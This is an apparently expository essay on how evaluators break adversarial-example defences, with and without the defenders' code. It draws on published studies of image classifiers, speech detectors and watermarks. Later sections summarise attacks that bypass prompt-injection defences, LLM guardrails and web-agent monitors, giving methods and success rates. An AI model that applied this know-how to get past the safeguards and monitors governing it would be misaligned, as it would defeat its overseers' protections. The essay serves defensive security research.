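Raff did all the reproductions himself and chose papers that interested him. Some described well-known algorithms for which he could consult lecture notes, which probably raised his success rate. His study also treats each attempt as a success or a failure, although one paper took him four and a half years. *Research Reproducibility as a Survival Analysis* (2020) instead measures difficulty by how long an independent implementation takes. On that view, some of the 93 failures may be attempts that ended too soon.

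A smaller study suggests that access to code makes a large difference. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (2024) reports an attempt to reproduce 22 highly cited AI studies, after eight of an initial 30 were dropped because they needed data or hardware the researchers couldn't get. The researchers reproduced half of the 22 at least in part, including 86% of the papers with both code and data and 33% of those with data only. These percentages fit 6 of 7 papers and 5 of 15, and such small samples make them imprecise. Authors who share code may also be more careful in other ways.

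None of these papers measures how often people rebuild *defences* successfully. If Raff's rate is a rough guide, about one re-implementation in three differs from the original in a way that affects the results. An evaluator who does not check their re-implementation cannot tell whether it is one of these.

### Did the evaluator break a different system?

The Sabre dispute suggested that researchers can easily dismiss an attack on someone else's reimplementation of their defence, and that the evaluator can't easily refute them without the original code. Their objection is sometimes right, as Defense-GAN and Raff's failures show.

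One reply is that a scientific claim is about a method, not a particular program. Raff argues that a sound and complete paper should be independently reproducible, and Athalye and colleagues similarly consider a defence's claims testable only if its authors specify the method completely. If an attack breaks a faithful re-implementation but not the original program, something missing from the paper must be protecting the original, and the paper has attributed the robustness to the wrong cause. Readers who built the defence from its description would get no protection.

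This reply answers the objection for anyone who wants to use or extend the published method. It doesn't settle whether the authors' program is robust, which matters to a company that runs it. The reply also assumes that the re-implementation is faithful. If the evaluator misread a clear description, the break is not evidence about the published method. The evaluator therefore has to show first that the re-implementation reproduces the defence's published success against the attacks used in the paper.

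Unlike running the original program, rebuilding a defence also tests the idea separately from one implementation, and an evaluator who writes new code is less likely to inherit a bug from the original evaluation. It makes the design easy to vary too, which can show things that a single trained model cannot. For example, Bhagoji and colleagues had proposed to defend a classifier by reducing each image to its main directions of variation (its principal components). Carlini and Wagner trained 26 versions of this defence with different numbers of components. The best was nearly three times as robust as the version that kept them all, but still less robust than almost any ordinary convolutional network, the standard design for images. When they held the architecture fixed by adding the reduction to a convolutional network, it brought no benefit.

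Re-implementing a defence can also reveal that it depends on an unnoticed detail of the dataset. A detector by Hendrycks and Gimpel used the finding that adversarial examples put unusual weight on the least important components of an image. Carlini and Wagner reproduced this finding on MNIST and traced it to the black border around the digits. The border pixels of an ordinary image are nearly always zero, but a typical attack changes them slightly, and the detector was responding to those changes. On CIFAR-10, which has no such border, the difference between adversarial and ordinary images disappeared.

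### Successful and failed attacks

A break and a failed attack carry unequal weight as evidence, and a small calculation shows how the quality of the re-implementation affects each. Let $r$ be the probability that the re-implementation is faithful and $a$ the probability that the evaluator breaks a faithful copy of a weak defence. Let $u$ be the probability that the evaluator breaks an unfaithful copy, whether or not the original is weak. Nobody can break a faithful copy of a defence that really is robust. A break then multiplies the odds that the defence is weak by

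$$\frac{ra + (1-r)u}{(1-r)u},$$

and a failed attack multiplies the odds that it is robust by

$$\frac{1 - (1-r)u}{1 - ra - (1-r)u}.$$

For illustration, take $a = 0.5$ and $u = 0.8$.

| Probability that the copy is faithful | Effect of a break on the odds of "weak" | Effect of a failed attack on the odds of "robust" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.635 (Raff's rate) | × 2.1 | × 1.8 |
| 0.95 (after good checks) | × 12.9 | × 2.0 |
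| Close to 1 | No upper limit | × 2 |

Checking that the copy matches the original defence makes a successful break far more convincing, but it adds almost nothing to the evidence from a failed attack. Even if the copy is certainly faithful, a failed attack multiplies the odds that the defence is robust by $1/(1-a)$, where $a$ is the probability that the evaluator would break a defence that isn't robust. That factor depends only on the evaluator's skill. Athalye and colleagues describe the underlying asymmetry, which is that an attacker needs one method that works, while a defender has to show that none does.

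In early studies, $a$ was often close to zero for the first attacks people tried. In *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, published in the same month as the first break of distillation, Papernot and McDaniel (2016) tested their own defence with a single-step gradient attack. It succeeded on 88% of images for an undefended network and on fewer than 1.5% for one distilled at a temperature of 100. The attack was too weak for its failure to count as evidence of robustness. Fidelity was not the problem, since they knew their system as well as anyone could.

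Even experienced attackers can fail at first. When Carlini and Wagner attacked their copy of the dropout detector with the loss function that had worked on earlier detectors, the detector still caught 60% of the adversarial examples. They worked out why the search was getting stuck, wrote a loss that averaged over many random versions of the network, and reached a success rate of 98%. If they had stopped after the first attempt, they would have reported that the detector was fairly robust. An evaluator without the code has another reason to doubt a finding of robustness, because an error in the copy can also make an attack fail.

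## How have defences fared once evaluators had the code?

In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues attacked thirteen defences from three leading machine learning conferences. They had the source code for every defence and circumvented all thirteen. Nearly all of the original papers included a test with an adaptive attack, which almost no papers did in 2017. The evaluators contacted all thirteen groups of authors, and the twelve that replied confirmed the results.

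Tramèr and colleagues chose defences that each illustrated a different idea. If they expected two to fail in the same way, they included only one. They reported on every defence they had chosen, whatever the outcome. They described how they arrived at each attack, including failed attempts, so readers can see which clues came from the paper and which from the code.

### From the paper to the attack

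The evaluators formed hypotheses from each paper and then from its source code. Whenever an attack failed, they revised the loss function and how they optimised it. They kept every attack as close to plain gradient descent as they could, because a simple attack's failure is easier to diagnose.

Sometimes the paper was enough to find the weakness. Pang and colleagues had trained several networks to differ in their predictions for the wrong answers, so that one adversarial example would not fool them all. They reported a robust accuracy of 48.4% under a small perturbation bound, but their PGD attack took only ten steps. Tramèr and colleagues suspected from the paper that the attack had stopped too early. The original evaluation code and trained networks saved them work, because they could test this by changing only the attack's settings. Accuracy fell to 26% with larger steps, 10% with 250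 steps and 7% with three attempts per image. A different kind of attack brought it to zero.

In another case, evaluators examined EMPIR, a defence that takes a majority vote among networks that store their numbers at different levels of precision. Low precision means rounding, so they suspected gradient masking, but the code ruled this out because it already contained a substitute gradient for the rounding, much like the one in BPDA. They therefore left the rounding alone and attacked the average of the networks' probabilities. Accuracy fell to 1.5% at a bound of 0.031, whereas the EMPIR paper had reported 13.5% at a bound more than three times as large.

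### Where the code changed the attack

Verma and Swami proposed a defence based on error-correcting codes. Each class has its own string of zeros and ones, each of several networks predicts one digit, and the system chooses the class whose string is closest to the predictions. An attacker who flips one or two digits should not change the answer. The reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 57% at a perturbation bound of 0.031 (about 8/255).

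The paper also reported an accuracy of nearly 40% at a bound of 0.5. The true figure cannot be much above 10%, by the same grey-image argument that Carlini used against Sabre. Verma and Swami took the steep fall in accuracy as evidence against gradient masking, but Tramèr and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion because accuracy had not fallen far enough.

They found the likely cause in the code. Each network ends in a sigmoid, a function that squeezes any score $z$ into the range from 0 to 1:

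$$\sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad \sigma'(z) = \sigma(z)\,\big(1-\sigma(z)\big)$$

The program then takes a logarithm and applies a softmax, and the attack takes another logarithm. This chain is numerically unstable. For example, 32-bit arithmetic rounds $\sigma(z)$ to exactly 1 once $z$ exceeds about 17, and the derivative becomes zero. The evaluators removed the sigmoid and the logarithm, changed the loss, and brought accuracy below 20%. They brought it below 5% by targeting each of the nine wrong classes in turn, with five random starts for each.

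Someone who rebuilt this defence from its description might well have computed the same function in a stable way and never encountered the masking. As with Sabre, breaking that copy would not have explained the published figure.

A defence called Mixup Inference, by another group under Pang, blends the input $x$ with $K$ randomly chosen images $s_k$ and averages the network's scores $z$ over the blends:

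$$\hat{z}(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} z\big(\lambda x + (1-\lambda)s_k\big)$$

With $\lambda = 0.6$, the input makes up 60% of each blend. The paper describes its adaptive attack in two conflicting ways. In the main text, the attack produces several adversarial examples for the same image and averages them. In the appendix, it runs PGD once and estimates the gradient from several blends. The source code showed that the attack averaged finished examples, which is the weaker method because an average of failed attacks is unlikely to succeed.

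Tramèr and colleagues ran PGD through the complete blending procedure, with new random images at every step. Accuracy fell from roughly 57% to 43.9%. Without any blending, the same network scores 42.5% under attack. An evaluator with only the paper could have thought of this attack, but could not have known which of the two attacks produced the published figure.

The most consequential discrepancy was in a detector by Hu and colleagues. It expects an ordinary image to pass two tests. Random noise should barely change the classifier's output, and a gradient attack should need only a few steps to change the predicted class. An adversarial example classified with high confidence resists noise, but changing its predicted class takes many steps, so it fails the second test.

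Hu and colleagues ran PGD with two loss functions, and it succeeded 8.5% of the time with one and more than 32% of the time with the other. The choice of loss function normally makes a difference of only a few percentage points, so the evaluators inspected the code and found that the PGD routine left out the sign operator. The length of each step therefore depended on the size of the gradient, which can be 0.00001 or less when the classifier is confident and close to 1 when it is unsure. As a result, the attack hardly changed the images on which the classifier was most confident. The paper never defined PGD, and Hu and colleagues later told the evaluators that they had left out the sign intentionally.

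The detector itself used the same routine to count steps. Anyone who rebuilt the defence from the paper would probably have used standard PGD there and so tested a different detector, one that Tramèr and colleagues think would have been more effective. They broke the actual one by finding a confidently misclassified image $x'$ and searching the line between it and the original,

$$x_\alpha = \alpha x' + (1-\alpha)x,$$

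for a point that passes both tests. Accuracy fell to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, and the detector flagged none of the attacks.

### What the code left open

Researchers who release the code for a defence do not always release the code they used to attack it. Yang and colleagues designed a detector for speech recognition that transcribes the beginning of a recording separately and compares the result with the beginning of the full transcript. Their own adaptive attack sometimes failed even with no limit on how much it could change the sound. An attack with no limit should always succeed, since the attacker could drown out the recording. Tramèr and colleagues suspected a fault in the complicated attack program but could not confirm it, because Yang and colleagues had not released the program. The version that Tramèr and colleagues wrote succeeded every time. On a scale of 65,536,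 it needed a median change of 46 units, compared with 41 for an undefended system.

Trained weights can matter as much as code. ME-Net, a purifier, deletes random pixels and reconstructs the picture. The evaluators obtained two trained models from its authors and reduced the accuracy of one from 35% to 15% and the other from 50% to 32%. They could not get a trained model for another version, which combined a slower reconstruction method with adversarial training. They left that version untested because training a model would have taken around ten years of processor time.

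Evaluators with full access did not always defeat a defence completely. Yin and colleagues used adversarial training to build a separate detector for each class. Tramèr and colleagues at first expected this defence to hold, but with the released models and a better loss function, they reduced its robust accuracy from 30% to 11% in one configuration and from 55% to 37% in the other. They doubted that a stronger attack would reduce it much further.

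### A recorded attack on the honeypot defence

Shan and colleagues presented the honeypot defence in 2020 at CCS, a leading computer security conference. During training, the developer plants a small pattern that makes the network give a particular wrong answer. An attack that follows gradients tends to find this easy route, and its adversarial examples then produce activity inside the network that resembles the activity the pattern produces. If $h(x)$ is the network's internal activity for an image and $\phi$ is the average activity for images that carry the pattern, the defence rejects $x$ when

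$$\frac{h(x)\cdot\phi}{\|h(x)\|\,\|\phi\|} > \tau$$

for a chosen threshold $\tau$. The usual measure for such a detector is its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random adversarial example as more suspicious than a random ordinary image. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Shan and colleagues reported at least 0.97 against existing attacks and 0.76 against their strongest adaptive attack, which could make changes 6.3 times as large.

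Shan and colleagues gave Carlini an early copy of the code for their honeypot defence, including a trained model and its planted patterns. Carlini (2020) reports in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks* that his first attack, which used a weighted sum of the classifier's loss and the detector's score, reduced the detector's AUC to 0.46. Shan and colleagues had tried the same formula without success, and Carlini could not explain why it worked for him. Both sides had the code, so the difference must come from how they ran the attack.

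A weighted sum can waste the permitted change by fooling the detector far more than necessary while the classifier still answers correctly. Carlini's improved attack works on only one goal at a time. If the classifier is still right, the attack takes a step to mislead it, but first removes the part of that step that would affect the detector. With $g_x$ as the classifier's gradient and $g_d$ as the detector's, the remaining direction is

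$$g_x - \frac{g_x\cdot g_d}{\|g_d\|^2}\,g_d.$$

This lowered the AUC to 0.02 within the original bound. The defence was also claimed to withstand an attacker who has the model but not $\phi$. Carlini answered that such an attacker can estimate $\phi$ by running an ordinary attack on many images and averaging the resulting internal activity.

Carlini (2020) recorded his screen as he broke a defence against adversarial examples, starting from the moment he first opened its code, and gives the times in *Realtime Screen Recording of Breaking a Defense to Adversarial Examples*.

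| Time (hours:minutes) | Stage reached |
|---|---|
| 0:00 | Opens the code and sets up his tools |
| 0:26 | Starts writing a standard PGD attack |
| 0:44 | Matches the result that the paper reports for this attack |
| 0:59 | Starts on a better loss function |
| 1:12 | AUC of 0.40, checked on a clean copy of the defence |
| 1:56 | AUC of 0.25 |
| 2:22 | AUC of 0.017 |

Carlini needed 44 minutes to confirm that his setup was working, even though he had a trained model. Without the code, he would first have had to build and train the defence. He considers two and a half hours a typical time and says that the attacks on the thirteen defences took about as long. He had been breaking defences for four years by then, so a newcomer with the same files would probably have been slower.

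Shan and colleagues responded by adding randomness and more layers to the defence, and Carlini did not test the new version. A year later, in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) attacked what appears to be the amended version, which ignores a random selection of the network's units. They used Shan and colleagues' trained models. With the detector set to reject 5% of ordinary images, their attack succeeded every time, compared with 2% in the defence paper. Because they had converted the models to another software framework, they asked Shan and colleagues to check the adversarial examples, which also evaded the original detector.

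Attacks in the same study reduced three other detectors to 0% accuracy. They took a few minutes of computing on CIFAR-10 and a few hours on ImageNet.

### Defences for language models

Most recent work on defences concerns language models. A prompt injection is text planted in a document or web page to make a model that reads it act against its user. In early 2025 Zhan and colleagues bypassed eight defences against prompt injection, with an attack success rate above 50% on each, according to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026).

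Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested twelve defences, each against one of the two threats. They describe three levels of access: white-box, black-box with the model's output scores or probabilities, and black-box with only the text it generates. The table gives the highest success rate achieved by an automated attack. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the underlying model for the four detectors and for the two prompt-injection defences that work by adding instructions.

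| How the defence works | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Adds instructions or markers to the model's input | Spotlighting 99%, Prompt Sandwiching 95%, RPO 98% |
| Trains the model on known attacks | Circuit Breakers 100%, StruQ 100%, MetaSecAlign 96% |
| Screens text with a separate detector | PromptGuard 94%, Protect AI 90%, Model Armor 90%, PIGuard 71% |
| Relies on something the attacker doesn't know | Data Sentinel bypassed in every case, MELON 95% |

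Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues used gradients against only one defence, RPO, and even there an attack without gradients did slightly better. White-box access therefore mattered much less than it had for image classifiers, where PGD depends on it. However, in the experiments that trained a language model to write attacks, the model still received the method section of each defence's paper.

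MELON has been tested against attackers with and without knowledge of how it works. The defence runs the model a second time with the user's request replaced by a neutral one, and raises an alarm if the model takes the same actions again. On one open model, Llama 3.3 70B, an attack with no knowledge of this mechanism succeeded in 76% of the 80 test scenarios. When the attacker knew both the paper and the implementation, the rate was 95%. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of knowing the paper from that of knowing the implementation, and Nasr and colleagues note that results vary a lot between runs of their search.

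The underlying model made a large difference. With GPT-5 Mini, the automated search, limited to 800 queries per scenario, succeeded in 75% of scenarios with no added defence and in between 47% and 81% with one. More than 500 people also attacked the defences in a competition. On the 29 combinations of scenario and defence where the two could be compared, at least one person succeeded every time, while the search succeeded in 69%.

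Some defences have resisted attacks better. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that every defence that relied on the model's own judgement failed under sustained attack, the strongest after about 250 rounds. It also reports that a filter on the output leaked nothing in 15,000 attempts, but the attackers could only send queries, so the filter has not been tested against anyone who knew its code. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most robust model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker had 150 queries and 66% at the largest budget.

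### Released code that does not run

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how often an outsider can use the code that authors release. The researchers wanted a large collection of working defences to test whether language models can write attacks. They searched almost all the papers posted to a large public preprint archive over ten years and narrowed them down in stages.

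| Stage | Papers left |
|---|---|
| All papers in the search | 612,495 |
| Possibly about adversarial examples | Just over 10,000 |
| Possibly about a defence | 1,652 |
| Certainly a defence, with code, and different from the others | 211 |
| Ran after a few hours of manual effort | 46 |

The fall from 1,652 to 211 doesn't measure how many authors release code, because the researchers also removed papers that were not about defences and dozens of near-identical versions of adversarial training. A more informative figure is that they could run 22% of the 211 defences with public code. Most of the others needed outdated libraries or lacked instructions for installation or for training a model. Carlini and colleagues stress that this does not make the papers wrong, and someone with more time or help from the authors could presumably have got some of the remaining defences working.

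Tramèr and colleagues had no such trouble with their thirteen defences. Most were less than two years old, and the team was in contact with their authors. Bryniarski and colleagues received code directly for one of their four detectors, but it was in MATLAB, which few machine learning researchers use, and they found it easier to re-implement the defence.

*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* reports that few earlier adaptive attacks have reproducible implementations either, which makes them hard to compare with new ones. Its baseline came from a public framework instead and broke 2 of 80 scenarios.

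### Does access explain the results?

The table lists the main studies of image and language-model defences by the access their evaluators had.

| Study | Access | Defences tested | Defences broken | Effort reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner (2017), detectors | Paper only for seven | 10 | 5 added no robustness, 5 added some | Seven re-implementations |
| Athalye and colleagues (2018) | Complete code for four, paper for five | 9 | 7, one of them partly | Re-implementation took five times as long as the attacks |
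| Croce and Hein (2020) | Trained models, or code to retrain them | 49 models | 13 fell by more than 10 points | One fixed attack, no tuning |
| Tramèr and colleagues | Code, often with trained models | 13 | 13, some only partly | About 2.5 hours per defence, according to Carlini |
| Carlini, honeypots | Code and trained model | 1 | 1 | 2.5 hours |
| Bryniarski and colleagues | Code for all four, not all of it usable | 4 | 4 | Minutes to hours of computing |
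| Carlini (2024), Sabre | Paper and three releases of the code | 1 | 1 | One changed line per release |
| Nasr and colleagues | Outputs, scores or weights, depending on the defence | 12 | 12 | Up to 800 queries per scenario in the automated search |

The table can't show how much access to code helps, mainly because nearly every adaptive attack succeeded. In the studies by Athalye, Tramèr, Bryniarski and Carlini (on Sabre), the evaluators broke 21 of the 22 image and speech defences for which they had code. Athalye and colleagues also broke four of the five for which they lacked complete code. The one defence that survived in each group was a form of adversarial training.

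The evaluators also chose which defences to attack. Nasr and colleagues left out defences that fix a model's plan before it reads any untrusted text, because their attack was bound to fail against these in most of the scenarios they selected. They add that such defences suit only a limited range of tasks. Including them would have lowered the share of defences broken, even with the same access.

Failed attacks seldom appear in print. When describing their benchmark, Carlini and colleagues note that researchers don't usually count breaking a single defence as a contribution, so published studies tend to break many at once. An evaluator who fails to break a defence has even less to publish. Tramèr and colleagues avoided this problem in their own study by reporting on every defence they had selected, but no one knows how many attempts other evaluators abandoned, or whether they had the code.

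Access to code also improved over the same years as the attacks did. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues had to invent BPDA to break some of the nine defences they studied. Two years later, Tramèr and colleagues had code for every defence and needed only known techniques. Comparing the two studies therefore can't separate the benefit of the code from the benefit of two more years of research. Carlini also co-authored every study except the one by Croce and Hein, so the results reflect what an exceptionally experienced attacker can do. Less experienced evaluators may depend more on the code.

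Evaluators who have only the paper can know very different amounts about the implementation. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) describes a layered defence for language models that look up documents, and prints the first layer's detectors in full, with their thresholds. A reader can use these details to evade that layer without running an optimisation. A paper this complete gives an attacker much of what the code would.

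Access may have a clearer effect on the time an attack takes. If rebuilding a defence takes five times as long as attacking it, and an attack takes two and a half hours, working code saves about twelve hours. That estimate combines figures from two sets of defences and assumes that the code runs. AutoAdvExBench reports that spending up to a few hours on each repository left nothing to attack in nearly four out of five cases.

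## Does hiding the implementation protect a defence?

If access to the code helps an evaluator, withholding it should hinder an attacker. The cleanest way to measure how much is to keep a defence fixed and change only what the attacker knows. Two experiments from 2026 come close to this. Both concern agents, which are language models that use tools such as a web browser or a company's booking system to carry out tasks for a user.

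### A guardrail tested at three levels of knowledge

*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that Uber runs around its customer-facing agents. A second language model checks each request before it reaches the agent and each reply before it reaches the customer, and returns "allow" or "block". It compares the message with a written list of allowed intents, the kinds of request the agent is meant to handle. Under such a list, a ride-booking assistant should refuse to give medical advice, even though the question is harmless.

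The developers used six closed-source language models as attackers and let them try again over several turns if the first attempt failed. They varied how much information they gave the attackers.

| What the attacker knew | Share of attacks blocked |
|---|---|
| The general architecture | Over 90% |
| The exact model and the structure of its prompt | Over 90% |
| The allowed intents, word for word | Over 85% for the most capable attacker |

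Only the list gave a marked advantage. Knowing the exact model added nothing once the attacker knew there was a guardrail. Pal and colleagues report lower limits rather than exact rates, so the size of the list's advantage is uncertain. For comparison, the guardrail blocked 97.0% of the attacks in their fixed benchmark, which nobody had adapted to the guardrail. Even the least informed attacker knew roughly how the system worked, so the test measures the value of hiding details, not of hiding the guardrail itself.

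The developers were testing their own system, and their attackers often would not attack. The models refused to write between 17% and 71% of the first-turn attacks. The paper doesn't say whether a refusal counted as a blocked attack. If it did, and $\rho$ is the share of attempts that the attacking model refused, then a reported blocking rate $B$ corresponds to

$$\frac{B - \rho}{1 - \rho}$$

of the attacks that it actually wrote. With $B = 0.85$, that would be 82% at the lowest refusal rate and 48% at the highest. These are rough limits, because the refusal rates cover first turns only and the attackers had several. An attacker with a model that doesn't refuse might do considerably better than the published figures suggest.

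Pal and colleagues published the intent lists for their benchmark but withheld the production prompt, citing security risks and proprietary details. This is consistent with their test, because the prompt includes both the instructions and the policy text, the kind of information that helped the attackers most.

### Web agents and a description of the defence

The knowledge gap was wider in a second experiment. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, placed pop-ups on local copies of ten websites. Each pop-up looked like an ordinary notice but had a button that led somewhere harmful. An attack succeeded if the agent requested a file, typed into a false sign-in page or granted a permission before the defence raised an alarm. One type of agent saw only screenshots, and the other also received a list of the page's buttons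 and fields. Each defence faced 180 pages per agent, with three runs of each page.

The unaware attacker used the same fixed page against every defence. The informed attacker received a description of the defence, including what it inspects, its prompts and its decision rules, but no source code or weights. This attacker could also revise the page over up to ten rounds, using the defence's responses as feedback.

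Averaged over all defences, the attack success rate rose from 78% to 92% for the screenshot agent and from 81% to 92% for the agent that also read page elements. The results varied widely between defences.

| Defence | Page-reading agent: unaware attacker | Page-reading agent: informed attacker | Screenshot agent: unaware attacker | Screenshot agent: informed attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3% | – | 92.0% | – |
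| SnapGuard (inspects the screenshot) | 15.9% | 80.6% | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| DeAction (checks each action against the user's task) | 70.4% | 74.1% | 60.9% | 88.3% |
| ICD (adds examples of cautious behaviour to the prompt) | 90.9% | 95.2% | 36.9% | 69.8% |
| WARD-2B (classifies the page's content) | 87.0% | 92.0% | 91.5% | 96.1% |

SnapGuard lost most of its protection once the attacker knew about it. Nearly all of its alarms came from a test of image complexity, and plain borders in the page-reading agent's screenshots pushed most pages below the threshold. The unaware attacker failed because of an incidental feature of the pages, which an attacker who knows about the test can change.

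Most of the other defences gave little protection even against attackers who did not know about them, so revealing their details could not weaken them much. WARD-2B stopped every pop-up from an older benchmark, in which the text openly states the harmful request. But the fixed pages from the new benchmark, which were not adapted to WARD-2B, succeeded about as often as they did with no defence, so keeping WARD-2B secret would not have helped.

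The informed attacker also had up to ten rounds, while the unaware attacker had one page, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of knowledge. Zhang and colleagues did not include an attacker with ten rounds but no description, which would have separated the effect of the description from that of the rounds. Nasr and colleagues' attacks on MELON succeeded more often when the attacker knew the paper and the implementation, which suggests that knowledge has some effect of its own.

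The informed attacker reached 92% using a description of each defence and feedback from up to ten rounds, without the source code or the weights. If an operator had published a full description of these defences and hidden only the code, hiding it would have given very little protection against such an attacker.

Hiding the agent's underlying model would not have helped much either. Zhang and colleagues tested pages that had worked against one model, unchanged, on two others behind the same defences. The success rate exceeded 80% in all 42 combinations. Because they selected only pages that had already worked, these rates measure how well successful attacks transfer to other models, not how often a new attack succeeds.

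### The 2017 contest

The 2017 contest at NIPS, the machine learning conference now called NeurIPS, tested hidden defences on a much larger scale. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) reports that the final round included 107 defences and 156 attacks. Attackers submitted programs to fool classifiers they had never seen, and the programs could not query a defence while running. The organisers ran the attacks on 5,000 secret photographs, with perturbation bounds from 4/255 to 16/255, and tested every defence on the resulting images.

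They ranked defences by average accuracy and calculated the worst case afterwards. If $A$ is the set of attacks and $\mathrm{acc}(d,a)$ is the share of images that defence $d$ classifies correctly after attack $a$, the two scores are

$$\text{average}(d) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A}\mathrm{acc}(d,a), \qquad \text{worst}(d) = \min_{a \in A}\,\mathrm{acc}(d,a).$$

| Defence | Rank | Average accuracy | Accuracy under the worst attack |
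|---|---|---|---|
| TSAIL | 1 | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| iyswim | 2 | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| Rafael Moraes | 24 | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| Best baseline from the organisers | 56 | 77.3% | 1.9% |

The average score reflects performance against an attacker picked at random from the entrants. The worst-case score better represents an attacker who can try several methods and keep the best one, and no defence scored above 53.6% on it. The winning defence failed badly against at least one attack in the contest, scoring 11.8%. TSAIL, which built that defence, also won both attack tracks, so at least one team of attackers knew how it worked, but Kurakin and colleagues don't say which attack produced the 11.8%.

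The hidden defences also had public parts. According to *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017), TSAIL's entry put a denoising network in front of each of four existing classifiers and averaged their scores. Two of the four came from a family of publicly available, adversarially trained networks, and TSAIL's winning attack used networks from that family as substitutes for the hidden defences. An attacker who guessed that entrants would build on well-known models could prepare for much of what they submitted.

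The organisers' baseline was even less secret. According to *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), the model's developers released it after the first round, so contestants could attack it with full access. Its worst score of 1.9% is consistent with the release having made it easier to attack, but the contest had no unreleased copy to compare it with.

In *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, Athalye and Carlini (2018) broke the winning method, a denoiser, using its released code and trained weights. Unmodified PGD reduced accuracy to 0% at a bound of 4/255, the smallest of the four in the contest. It could also produce any wrong answer they chose, with 100% success. Because the denoiser has a usable gradient and no randomness, its only protection against a standard attack was the attacker's ignorance of it. The contest entry averaged four defended classifiers,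 and Athalye and Carlini don't say whether the released version did too, so they may not have attacked exactly the system that won.

The runner-up, iyswim, relied on randomisation. It came from Xie, whose random resizing and padding defence Athalye and colleagues reduced to 0% accuracy in their study of nine defences. The two best methods in a contest that hid the defences from attackers therefore both fell to 0% when attackers had the code.

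Attacks that did not need access to the defences were also improving. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) describes a new transfer attack tested on rebuilt versions of the top three defences and on three baseline networks. The attack succeeded 73.0% of the time on average, compared with 66.4% for the attack that had won the contest a few months earlier. The defences' accuracy had therefore depended partly on how good transfer attacks were in October 2017.

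### Removing watermarks with and without knowing the method

A watermark is a signal hidden in an image so that a detector can identify where the image came from. Companies often keep their watermarking methods confidential to make removal harder. A NeurIPS 2024 contest, Erasing the Invisible, tested whether this helps by running two tracks. In the black-box track, contestants received watermarked images and no information about the methods. In the "beige-box" track, they knew which method had marked each image but not the method's settings.

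*First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge* (Shamshad, Bakr and colleagues, 2025) describes the entries that won both tracks. The organisers set the detector to raise a false alarm on about one unmarked image in a thousand. After the winning attacks, the detector still found the watermark in 4.3% of the images in the black-box track and 3.7% in the beige-box track. With 300 images per track, the difference is about two images.

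The two tracks used different images and watermarks, however, so the gap is weak evidence of how much knowing the method helps. The team from Sharif, for example, left 6.3% of watermarks detectable when it didn't know the method and 12.7% when it did. Knowing the method is unlikely to have made its attack worse, so the watermarks in the beige-box track were probably harder for that team to remove, or it made a different trade-off between removing the watermark and preserving the picture. Entrants had to do both, and the winners accepted slightly more detectable watermarks in return for better images.

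The contest is better evidence that hiding the method did not protect the watermarks. *A Technical Report on "Erasing the Invisible"* (2025), by the organisers, reports similar results for other entrants, with the top five teams in both tracks removing the watermark from at least 89% of images on average. The winners began the black-box track by examining the images for traces of the watermarks, which revealed something about the methods used, and sorted the images into four groups according to what they found.

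Contestants could submit entries for scoring up to five times a day, which gave them some feedback. A real attacker might get none if the detector is private, or much more if it is offered as a public service.

### Hidden preprocessing

Image classification systems usually crop, resize or compress an image before classifying it, and companies don't have to disclose how. Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022), in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, tested how much this undisclosed preprocessing protects a system from an attacker who can only send images and see the predicted class.

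An attacker who can only query the system learns by sending many slightly different images and watching for the answer to change. Preprocessing usually maps many different images to the same result, so several of these images become identical before they reach the model. The attacker learns nothing from the duplicates, and also uses part of the permitted change on details that the system discards.

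Cropping shows how much is wasted. Suppose that a system accepts an image of 256 × 256 pixels and keeps the central 224 × 224. If an unaware attacker spreads the change evenly, and the model must still receive a change of a certain size, the whole change has to be larger by a factor of

$$\sqrt{\frac{256^2}{224^2}} = \frac{256}{224} \approx 1.14.$$

This is close to the 8% to 16% increase that Sitawarin and colleagues measured in the average distance between the original and the adversarial image. The waste grows when the system shrinks a large picture. A common method keeps single pixels and discards their neighbours, and shrinking from 1024 × 1024 to 224 × 224 this way should increase the distance by a factor of about 4.6. In one of their attacks, the average distance rose by about that much, from 3.6 to 16.5. The largest effect they highlight is a rise from 3.7 to 28.5, more than sevenfold.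 Running the attacks for longer and tuning their settings did not solve the problem.

Sitawarin and colleagues point out that defences based on preprocessing are largely ineffective in a white-box setting, where the attacker has the full code. An attacker without the code first has to find out what the preprocessing is, but the researchers' method often identified a common preprocessing step with only a few hundred queries. Once the attacker knew the step, the attack worked as well as it did on the model alone. For the cropped images, the average distance for the same attack fell from 4.2 back to 3.6.

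The recovery depends partly on a property of the preprocessing. Cropping, resizing and rounding to fixed levels generally leave an image unchanged if it has already been through the same step:

$$t(t(x)) = t(x),$$

where $t$ is the preprocessing. An attacker who knows $t$ can therefore work with images that pass through it unaltered, and the queries stop going to waste. Sitawarin and colleagues found that even their least efficient attack with this knowledge did better than every attack without it. Learning the preprocessing mattered more than having the best attack.

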